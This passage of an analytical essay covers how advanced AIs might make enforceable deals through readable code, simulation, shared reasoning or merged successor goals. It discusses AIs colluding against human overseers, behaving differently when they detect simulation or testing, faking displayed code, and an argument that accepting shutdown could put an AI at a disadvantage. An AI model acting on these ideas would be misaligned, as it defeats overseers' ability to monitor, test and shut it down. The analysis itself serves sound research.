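Experts have made mistakes here too. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof-checking language Lean to settle several cases that Critch and colleagues had left open, and found an error in one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large *k*, this program defects against everyone, but Critch and colleagues had said that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the program proves the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false. In logic, a conditional with a false first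 half counts as true, so this one is self-fulfilling whatever the opponent does.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. On real computers, it is not known whether two PrudentBots would cooperate when each one's two searches have the same length limit. The answer depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that another search will fail.

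Superintelligences would presumably make fewer mistakes about such programs, but they would still have to choose the right design before revealing it, and a design that looks more generous can be worse.

### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

Proofs are hard to find when an opponent's code is hard to understand. Simulating the opponent avoids this problem, but two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents this endless loop by adding a little randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

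Suppose ε is 0.05 and two such programs meet. Each simulated program also has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise starts another simulation. On average, the chain contains 20 programs, counting the original. The last one cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the original. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty and each get 3.

If a player instead submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time and the player's expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. A player whose program cooperates half the time gets about 2.34, because Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. That is still less than the 3 from full cooperation. With these payoffs, full cooperation is the best reply whenever ε is at most 1/3. The scheme resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games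 that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

Oesterheld's program is easy to write and requires no understanding of how its opponent works. Unlike FairBot, it occasionally cooperates with a defector, which lowers its payoff by 0.05 on average in this example. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that one player can submit this simulating program and the other a proof-based FairBot, and both will cooperate in equilibrium. Designers who never spoke to each other could therefore choose different methods and still reach an agreement.

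Simulation is harder to keep finite in larger groups. In a group of 20 AIs, a program that simulated all 19 others with probability 0.95 would start about 18 simulations on average, and each of those would start about 18 more, so the process might never stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened list and so runs fewer levels, which guarantees that the process stops.

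### Many enforceable deals

These programs make cooperation enforceable, but they do not determine which agreement the players will reach. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that a program equilibrium exists for every set of payoffs the players can produce by choosing their strategies independently, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates only 40% of the time. A gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Both players can submit a program that assigns these roles and defects if the text of the other player's program is different. If A submits anything else, it gets at most 1, so A does better by accepting 1.2. Programs of the same kind can enforce the reverse deal,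 an equal split, and many outcomes that are worse for both players than the equal split.

The game had only one equilibrium without readable code, but it has a great many with it, and the players disagree about which is best. They therefore face the problem of dividing a gain again, this time when they choose their programs. If B can publish, before A has chosen, an unalterable program that demands 4.2, A's best reply is to give in. Open-source game theory thus supports Yudkowsky's claim that AIs could enforce agreements without a court, but it gives much less support to the claim that they would quickly settle on an agreement.

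Levine describes a partial remedy proposed by Oesterheld and Conitzer. The owners of several agents change the agents' incentives and available actions so that no owner does worse than before, and they can do this without predicting how the agents will play. For example, if two owners' agents might destroy each other's equipment, the owners could tell them to bargain just as hard but to settle any fight in a simulation. This would save both owners' equipment, although the owners would still disagree about who should get more.

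The folk theorem also covers only cases where one player changes its program at a time. It therefore does not solve the case of the three firms, where some pair would always do better by leaving together, however the profits were divided.

### Hotz's objections

In 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky, and they disagreed about whether superintelligences could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The next day Hotz wrote that he was 99% sure such cooperation is impossible for two complex systems with limited time in the real world. He accepted the result of Barasz and colleagues for the programs they study. But he expected AIs to keep resembling "inscrutable weight matrices" more than formal systems, perhaps forever, and he could not see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other. (A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many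 billions of them.) He added that source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

Cooper and colleagues partly agree, writing that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about an opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network. This is one reason they prefer simulation. Hotz is also right that no method can predict the behavior of every possible program, but an AI does not need one. It can refuse to cooperate with programs it cannot understand, as DUPOC does, which gives other AIs a reason to make themselves understandable.

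Agreements also don't require certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If *q* is 0.95, two of these agents playing each other will both cooperate at least 90% of the time. Each must still prove something about the other's probability of cooperating, so the variant weakens Hotz's objection but doesn't remove it.

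Simulation works on neural networks, but the calculations above assume that a program cannot tell whether it is running in a simulation. A capable AI with access to news, cameras and market prices might be able to tell, and could then cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that an AI observed only on test inputs can behave differently on every other input. Whoever runs the simulation would have to reproduce the AI's real situation closely enough to fool it, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable.

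Hotz's reluctance to reveal code is reasonable. The code might contain the lowest price a negotiator would accept, or a flaw that lets a rival take control of it. And anyone who has the full weights of a neural network can run copies of it. But in the prisoner's dilemma above, disclosure raises a player's payoff from 1 to 3, so it is worthwhile if it does the player less than 2 points of harm. Players can also limit who sees the code. In Tennenholtz's setup, both players give their programs to one computer, where the programs read each other and output nothing except their moves. Neither owner has to see the other's code, though both have to trust the computer.

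### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

All of these results assume that each program receives the true text of its opponent. In reality, A could show B a copy of FairBot and run a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each player can replace its program with one that makes any move the player chooses, without changing what the other player observes. They prove that if neither player chooses its program at random, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect, as they would if they couldn't read each other's code.

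Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. Suppose B detects a false program with probability *t* and then defects. A cheat gets 5 if B misses the false program and 1 if B detects it, or 5 − 4*t* on average. This is less than the 3 from honest cooperation if *t* is more than one half. But if undetected cheating were worth 100, B would have to detect about 98% of false programs. Inspection therefore has to be more reliable when agents could gain more by cheating, and an agreement not to seize everything from each other needs far better inspection than an agreement about one shipment of computer chips.

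Duclaux and colleagues found a similar threshold when they simulated populations of eight simple programs with partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that inspection removes. In one version, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that their opponent deserved it. With transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence cooperated from a transparency of 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds come from a small set of chosen programs, so they are a poor guide to how much real AIs would need to know about each other. But the results suggest that a modest improvement in inspection could suddenly change how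 much AIs cooperate, including against their human overseers.

Trusted hardware is one way to check that the program an agent displays is the one it is running. A chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has inspected. It must then trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the chip against tampering. The signature also covers only that chip, so the owner could run a different program on other hardware.

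Trusted hardware works equally well for ordinary software and for neural networks, because a network's weights are also a file. It establishes which program is running, but not what that program will do. Two AIs that were certain of each other's weights might still be unable to predict each other, and even identical networks can behave differently if their owners give them different instructions.

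In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if inspecting minds proves hard, AIs may redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy to other AIs. They concede that this sounds like a lot of trouble but think the gains from guaranteed agreements could be enormous. Hotz, however, argues that anyone who writes code without bugs is working too slowly and will lose to faster rivals. An AI that gave up capability to become legible could lose in the same way. Whether the gains would outweigh this disadvantage depends on how much capability an AI must give up to become legible, and nobody has yet built a highly capable legible AI from which to measure that.

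### What work in 2026 has changed

For ordinary software, Hotz's doubts about proof look weaker than they did in 2023, when he wrote that people rarely use proof languages such as Lean because searching for programs in them is harder. But AI agents took about two months to write most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. Lean checked every theorem, so nobody had to trust the agents.

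However, the programs in those proofs are only a few lines long, and each only cooperates or defects. Proving that a program will keep a complicated agreement also requires a precise statement of what counts as keeping it. Programmers today can write most of that statement for a rule such as "release the payment when the goods arrive", but nobody can do so for "do not harm my interests".

Hotz's description still fits neural networks. Levine writes that even the engineers who design today's AIs can often follow their thinking only by reading the text that the models write while they reason, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their simple programs and large neural networks. They expect interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, to help because it could identify the parts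 of a model's computation that let other agents predict its behavior. But FairBot would need a proof of how billions of weights will behave on every input, and knowing what one part of a network usually does doesn't provide that.

In late 2026, AIs could plausibly make the agreements described here through ordinary software, but not yet by interpreting each other's neural networks. Ordinary software may be enough for many purposes. Two neural networks could negotiate however they liked, then put money, computing time or access keys under the control of a small program that both had verified. The program would carry out the deal even if both networks remained opaque. This works only for things that a program can control. It would not stop either AI from secretly building weapons somewhere else. To rely on a promise not to do that, the other AI would still need to know what the network itself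 is going to do.

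## Cooperation by reasoning alone, without contact or contract

Two AIs that cannot read each other's programs might still cooperate if they reason alike. Each could expect the other to reach the same conclusion it does, and so make the move it wants both of them to make. They would not need a court, a contract or even a way to communicate.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his magazine columns. In 1983 he had written to 20 friends and asked each to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. That one choice would apply in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other 19. The payoffs were those used earlier, in dollars, so each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

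Hofstadter compared the choice to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If his letter also has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate. He thought this would hold even if the other answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes, because any reasoning that leads one player to defect would already have led the others to defect.

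Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. Even some of the six had not followed Hofstadter's reasoning. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

By Hofstadter's definition, superrational players must rely on one another to be rational, to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on without end, so a small doubt can grow. He describes a game in which each of 20 people can push a button for a sure $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worth the risk only if there is more than a 10% chance that the other 19 will all refrain. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to refrain. A player who hesitates has to assume that the others do too, which makes refraining riskier and gives everyone more reason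 to hesitate. Hofstadter thought the brightest players would notice this problem soonest, so a group of slower thinkers might do better.

### Playing against a copy

The argument is easiest to assess when the other player is an exact copy. Joe Carlsmith, on the blog Hands and Cities, imagines two identical, deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. They must make the same move, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. What they should do depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts.

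Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action that causes the best results. One twin's move does not cause the other's, so defecting is still the dominant strategy. Twins that reason causally both defect and get 1 each. Carlsmith considers this a reason to doubt the theory.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Each twin's choice is evidence of the other's, so each expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperates. The drawback, according to the blog Technically Exists (2024), is that such an agent takes every statistical correlation into account. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a liking for chewing gum. Refusing gum would be good news about one's genes, but it would not change them. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that someone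 who refuses gum because of this argument learns nothing about the gene, because the argument already explains the refusal, just as a sprinkler explains wet grass without any rain.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may run in several places, as two pocket calculators can do the same addition. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results if every copy of the function gave it. Both twins run the same function, so an output of "cooperate" gives each twin 3. Refusing gum has no such advantage, because the gene does not run the function.

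*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique, calls the theory's recommendations "insane" in several cases, including the one with the twin. A causal theorist can point out that each twin would have got 5 by defecting while the other cooperated. Defenders answer that identical programs with identical inputs cannot produce that outcome. The theory also requires an agent that will in fact cooperate to work out what would follow if its function returned "defect". That premise is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5, and researchers have no agreed method for reasoning from such premises.

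Oesterheld notes that no experiment can settle the dispute, because a causal theorist can always say that the copy would have cooperated anyway. But an AI that reasons causally might still cooperate with its own copies. If it learns that its owner will copy it tomorrow and make the copies play this game, it gains by committing now to cooperate, because its state today will cause what the copies do. This commitment covers only copies made afterwards, so it gives the AI no reason to cooperate with a rival that already exists.

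### How alike two agents must be

Most agents are not exact copies of each other. Suppose A thinks B will make the same move as A with probability *r*. Cooperating is then worth 3*r* to A, and defecting is worth 5(1 − *r*) + *r* = 5 − 4*r*. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates if *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

Even if A expects B to cooperate, A may do better by defecting. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability 0.9 if A cooperates and 0.6 if A defects. A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 from defecting, so A defects. If *q* is the chance that B cooperates when A defects, cooperating is better for A only if it raises that chance by more than (1 + *q*)/3, which is at least a third.

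Learning what the other players will do can remove the reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is very good at predicting people's answers tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. A player who believes this learns almost nothing more about the others from their own choice, so everyone defects. They would also defect if the postal worker had predicted that everyone else would cooperate. Human players show a similar pattern. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97% of people defected when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they did not know.

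Superintelligences would presumably be good at predicting each other, so this kind of cooperation could become harder for them. One remedy is for an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about the other players, which decision theorists call updatelessness. If everyone had decided beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker said, a forecast of defection could no longer be self-fulfilling.

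### Logical handshakes

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to use their models of each other to reach agreements, which he calls logical handshakes. Each agent cooperates because it has worked out that the other will cooperate if and only if it does. FairBots do this by proving things about code they can read. *AGI Ruin* extends the idea to AIs that have only "probability distributions over" each other's code. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer cannot tell what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, provided the checker can verify the commitment.

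Both agents need fairly accurate models of each other. Suppose A assigns probability *m* to B matching A's move, and otherwise expects B to defect. Cooperating is worth 3*m* to A and defecting is worth 1, so A cooperates if *m* exceeds 1/3. B must be similarly confident in A, and that confidence has to depend on what A is really like.

They also need decision procedures that respond to such predictions. An AI that reasons causally will defect in a single prisoner's dilemma however well it understands its partner, and a partner that foresees this will defect as well. Like PrudentBot, agents that use functional decision theory defect against a program that always cooperates, so they aren't friendly by nature.

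Finally, they need the same idea of what counts as cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma has two labeled moves, but "half the universe" could mean half the stars, half the usable energy or half of what each AI could achieve if it had the whole universe.

### Different designs and one-sided prediction

AIs from rival companies may have quite different designs. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that such differences should matter less as AIs improve, because they will lose their individual biases and converge on the truth. This is plausible for predictions about the world, but two agents could agree on every fact about the twins and still choose differently because one of them considers only what its choice causes. Professional philosophers disagree about this too. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to a related puzzle and about 20%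 gave the opposite answer.

Different goals are less of an obstacle. A decision theory is about how to achieve a goal, so an AI that wants staples and one that wants paperclips could use the same theory. They might not even need to use the same theory, since Oesterheld finds that superrationality works under most non-causal theories.

One-way prediction is a bigger problem. Suppose A can predict B, but B cannot tell whether A is honest or a cheat. An honest A cooperates exactly when it predicts that B will, while a cheat always defects. If B cooperates, A does better by cheating. B can foresee this, so both defect and get 1, although A would have preferred to be predictable and get 3.

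B can avoid this outcome without perfect insight. Let *u* be the chance that B cooperates with an honest A, and *v* the chance that it cooperates with one that cheats. A's average payoff is 1 + 2*u* if it is honest and 1 + 4*v* if it cheats, so A prefers honesty only if *u* is more than twice *v*. A much weaker B would struggle to meet this condition, because a superintelligent A could probably imitate an honest agent very well.

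### Choosing a deal without talking

Even agents that fully expect each other to cooperate may not know which deal to carry out. Oesterheld imagines three players who own cakes and must send them to each other in boxes without communicating. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. The table shows what they own at the start and after two possible exchanges. The numbers in brackets are how much each player values those cakes, counting a cake of the player's less preferred flavor as 1.

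| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (1) |
| **Exchange X** | 3 vanilla (6) | 1 strawberry (4) | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (2) |
| **Exchange Y** | 2 vanilla (4) | 2 strawberry (8) | 2 vanilla (2) |

Both exchanges make everyone better off, but player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y. If player 2 sends boxes according to X while player 3 follows Y, player 3 ends up with a single vanilla cake and gains nothing. Being similar does not help the players much here, because they are in different positions and "do what I would do" has no clear meaning.

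Oesterheld proposes that all players maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with weights that give each player equal gains. The players would have to arrive independently at the same weights and the same scale for comparing gains. This is easier than guessing a whole plan, but they could still disagree.

Agents that disagree about what is fair can limit their losses by sometimes accepting offers they consider unfair. Suppose A thinks an even split of 100 is fair and B demands 60. If A accepts with probability 0.83, B expects 0.83 × 60 = 49.8, slightly less than the 50 it would get from an even split. B therefore gains nothing by demanding 60, but the two still usually make a deal.

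Similarity can even be a handicap when a deal requires agents to play different roles. Hofstadter imagines a game in which one of 20 people can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. If the 20 are identical reasoners and don't randomize, either all of them send a telegram or none do, so nobody wins. Their best plan is for each to send one with probability 1/20, but this produces exactly one telegram only about 38% of the time. If they could talk, they could draw lots to choose the sender, and someone would win every time.

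### Cooperating with strangers

Assadi and Filan discussed a more ambitious version of the idea in their AXRP interview in February 2026. Filan described two agents in different galaxies, each able to do something the other would value. Each works out that the other exists and will help if and only if it helps too, so both help. This is called acausal coordination, because neither agent's action causes the other's. Assadi accepted that it could work between agents who know enough to simulate each other. He thought humans could take part too, perhaps by training a model on human data.

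But Assadi rejected the idea that an agent could cooperate in this way with others it knows nothing about. He said that by that reasoning, he could make up any entity with any preferences and would have to trade with it. He compared this to Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures people who did not help create it. If one invented being rewards an action, it is always possible to invent another that punishes the same action.

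Filan answered with an argument of Oesterheld's. The universe is probably large enough to contain a vast number of civilizations that can never contact one another, and some of them probably think about such problems much as humans do. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can do 1 more unit of good by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who also value art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover whose world is already full of art may be able to relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little. If the first person chooses to help the distant agents, that is evidence that others who reason similarly will help too.

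An agent can have reason to cooperate even if its choice is only very weak evidence of what each distant agent will do. If its cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more to do so. Agents do not have to repay those who help them, or even know that they were helped. Oesterheld also doubts that many agents would deliberately do the opposite of what similar reasoners do, since evolution would rarely favor such behavior. Filan made a similar point, but Assadi replied that distant agents might have goals opposed to those of their would-be partners, and that having evolved seemed a very weak constraint on those goals.

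Assadi's objection works against any single imagined partner, because an opposite partner is just as easy to imagine. It is less convincing against a whole population if evolution makes some goals more common than others. However, Oesterheld claims that we have only "at least weak evidence" about what distant agents want, so agents who cooperate this way may not know much about how to help one another.

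The argument also depends on there being far more agents than a group of AIs on Earth would include. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, each of 20 players can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to their own. An evidential reasoner cooperates if doing so raises each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a billion players, an increase of a few billionths would be enough. With two players, even perfect correlation would not justify cooperating, because each would give up $5 to receive $2. Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, where there are fewer agents and ordinary cooperation is usually more important. Twenty superintelligences would need much stronger correlations than distant civilizations do. Copies of one model might have them, but AIs with different designs would first have to learn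 a great deal about how the others make decisions.

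## Merging goals or building a shared successor

Two AIs with separate goals need some assurance that neither will cheat. If both adopted the same compromise goal, they would no longer have a reason to cheat. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list, and the idea has become one of the main arguments for expecting AIs to coordinate far better than humans do.

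### One inspection instead of permanent enforcement

Dai began with two companies that could both gain by working together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has a larger staff whose members pursue their own interests at its expense.

AIs have the same choice, and Dai thought merging might suit them much better. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how much the agent wants it. For an AI that wants paperclips, that could be the number of paperclips that exist. If the other AI values staples in the same way and the two weights are equal, the successor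 values one more staple as much as one more paperclip.

A contract needs enforcement for as long as someone could gain by breaking it. Once the successor controls everything, the original AIs can no longer break the deal, and the successor has no wish to break it and no employees with interests of their own. The original AIs need to check only once, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

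Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that everyone had done so. That process might stop when two large groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

Dai returned to the idea in 2019 and drew two conclusions. The first was a reply to Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Such retirees mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property, and Hanson hoped the robots would keep the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use such law. He also concluded that an AI that lets humans shut it down could not merge with one that doesn't, so this safety measure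 might put an AI at a disadvantage.

### Which weights both AIs would accept

Suppose A and B together control 100 units of resources, and the balance of power between them is 60 to 40. A conflict would destroy 20 units and divide the other 80 in the same ratio, leaving A with 48 and B with 32. A shared successor would have all 100 units. Both AIs gain if the successor spends between 48 and 68 units on A's goal and the rest on B's. Splitting the 20 saved units evenly would give A's goal 58 units and B's 42.

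The weights that produce such a division depend on how much each AI values additional resources. If each AI's utility is proportional to the resources spent on its goal, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would spend everything on A's goal, because each unit counts for more there. B would get nothing, so it would rather fight. The AIs could solve this problem with a lottery in which the successor pursues only A's goal with a probability between 0.48 and 0.68, and otherwise only B's. The loser could not back out, because it would no longer control anything.

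Most goals probably have diminishing returns, at least over some range. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of the resources spent on its goal. A successor that gives A's goal a weight of *w* and the other AI's goal a weight of 1 − *w* divides its resources between them in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)².

| Weight on A's goal | Spent on A's goal | Spent on B's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
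| 0.45 | 40.1 | 59.9 | A refuses |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Both accept |
| 0.55 | 59.9 | 40.1 | Both accept |
| 0.60 | 69.2 | 30.8 | B refuses |

Both accept any weight from about 0.49 to 0.59. A weight of 0.6 matches the balance of power but would leave B with less than the 32 it could get by fighting. The weights also depend on the units of measurement. An AI that counted staples in thousands would want the same things, but its utility would need a weight 1,000 times as large to have the same influence.

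To merge, the AIs must still bargain over where in this range to settle, and until they agree, each has a reason to hide information. If A can convince B that the balance of power is 70 to 30, the range for A's share moves from 48–68 to 56–76. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes that secure AI systems act as intermediaries for human groups, so that the groups could share sensitive information without fear of wider disclosure. A and B could use such an intermediary to compare their strength, but they would first have to find or build one that both trusted.

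### Fixed weights and shifting weights

A successor that did not use consistent weights would waste things its makers want. Suppose it gives up three paperclips to make one more staple in one factory, but passes up the chance to make one more staple in a second factory by giving up only one paperclip. If it made that staple in the second factory instead, it would have two more paperclips and just as many staples. To avoid such waste, it has to trade paperclips against staples at the same rate in all its decisions, and the weights set that rate.

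The economist John Harsanyi proved a general result of this kind, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the version used here. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. If the parties have the same beliefs about the world, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities for some fixed choice of weights. To see why, plot each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the successor can also choose between policies at random, the points form a shape without dents. Through any point on its upper right edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Every point on this edge is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine which one A and B should choose.

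Fixed weights stop working when the parties have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them after seeing its color. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, they are in effect betting on the color, and each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

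No fixed weights can make the robot do this. Whatever the cake's color, it would give Alice all of it if her weight were above 2/3, give Bob all of it if her weight were below 1/3, and cut it in half if her weight were in between. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot sees. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice's is above 2/3 and she gets the whole cake.

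Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of this work, describes the situation as two agents building a third, as Dai had proposed. Dai's successor would average its makers' beliefs as well as their goals. With equal weights, such a robot would consider red and green equally likely and cut the cake in half, leaving Alice and Bob with 20 each.

The weights can change a lot. Suppose A considered each of 20 independent events 60% likely, B considered each 50% likely, and all 20 happened. If the weights started equal, A's would now be about 38 times B's. B would regret the deal, and Critch and Russell warn that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. If B had only promised to pursue the joint goal, it might try to return to its original one. A successor that already holds all the assets avoids this problem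 because it doesn't need B's consent.

This result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Alice should hesitate to bet if she thinks Bob may have seen the cake. Superintelligences that had shared all their evidence might have little left to bet on, in which case fixed weights would be nearly right.

### Hanson's objection

Dai argued in 2019 that AIs could coordinate much more easily than humans. Hanson replied that this seemed implausible on its face, though he was open to arguments. Hanson had written earlier that agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate quite badly, because coordination also depends on many other factors.

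Dai was puzzled by this, since most real coordination costs seemed to come from differences in values, and asked what else contributed. Dai offered a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will explore a far wider range of possible minds than evolution did. Some of those minds must be much better at coordination than humans, and that advantage should help them spread. Dai conceded that designers might have to give up some of this ability to get something else they want, but saw no reason to expect that by default.

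Hanson is right that shared values are not enough for coordination. Two rescue teams that both want to save a lost hiker may search the same valley and leave another unsearched because neither knows the other's plan. A merged AI running in many data centers would still have to divide up work and act on incomplete reports. But the rescue teams could solve their problem by talking, since neither has a reason to lie. Merged AIs would have no reason to lie to each other either, and they could exchange far more information than people can. The remaining work of coordination would therefore limit how much AIs gain by merging, but the gain could still be large.

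Dai's argument about the range of possible minds is weaker. It shows that minds with a great talent for coordination are probably possible, but it gives little evidence about when anyone will build them or how powerful they will be compared with other AIs. Companies choose AIs that serve their owners, so a company that needs an AI to negotiate with a competitor would avoid one that might merge with the competitor's AI. Hanson later called it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system.

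### Can AIs extract and combine their goals?

The proposal is easiest to picture for AIs that store their goals in one place, as a formula that another program can copy. Current AIs are neural networks, and nobody writes their goals into them as a formula. Assadi said on AXRP that neither AIs nor human brains keep their values in "a separate value file". He was explaining why he expects AIs' values to drift as people build and copy new generations. The same fact makes merging harder, because an AI whose goals are mixed up with its knowledge and habits may have no separate set of goals to merge.

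Critics raised a similar objection to Dai in 2019, and Dai answered that the AIs need not write their goals down as formulas. They could find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai expected AIs that couldn't separate their goals in this way to lose to AIs that could and were nearly as intelligent. This assumes that an AI can have separable goals without losing much capability, and nobody knows whether that is true.

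Another approach needs no access to the inside of either network. A and B could each score millions of imagined outcomes, then together train the successor to seek outcomes with a high weighted score. However, each would have a reason to exaggerate. If A scores a factory site at 100 when it values the site at only 10, the successor will favor A whenever the two disagree about that site. Limiting the total points each can award would reduce the problem, because exaggerating one score would leave fewer points for other outcomes. The successor might also misjudge outcomes unlike any that A and B had scored.

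Some goals make merging unattractive even when an AI can extract them. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't care who makes them, but one that wants to make the paperclips itself, or to go on existing, would lose something by handing everything to a successor.

Engineers already use a technique called model merging, which is different from merging goals. They average the weights inside several neural networks, usually ones that started as copies of the same network, to combine their skills or get more reliable performance. These weights are unrelated to the weights in a compromise goal. Meta averaged models from different training runs when it made Llama 3 in 2024, and in 2025 the Canadian company Cohere merged specialist models for tasks such as coding and mathematics into its model Command A.

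Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can fail badly. Suppose two tiny networks each have one neuron that detects paperclips and one that detects staples, but in the opposite order. Each neuron in the averaged network then responds partly to both objects, so the network can't tell them apart. Even when the averaged network works, its goal may not be a compromise between the original networks' goals, because a network's behavior isn't proportional to its weights. So although model merging shows that AIs are easier to combine than human brains, it gives little evidence that two AIs could negotiate a compromise goal and reliably install it.

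### Building a successor or an enforcer that both sides trust

AIs might also keep their own goals and jointly build another AI, sometimes called a treaty bot, to enforce a treaty between them. This requires less than a full merger because they only have to specify the treaty, not everything they care about. But an enforcer that can stop either party from secretly building weapons must be powerful, so a mistake in its goals could be as dangerous as a mistake in a successor's.

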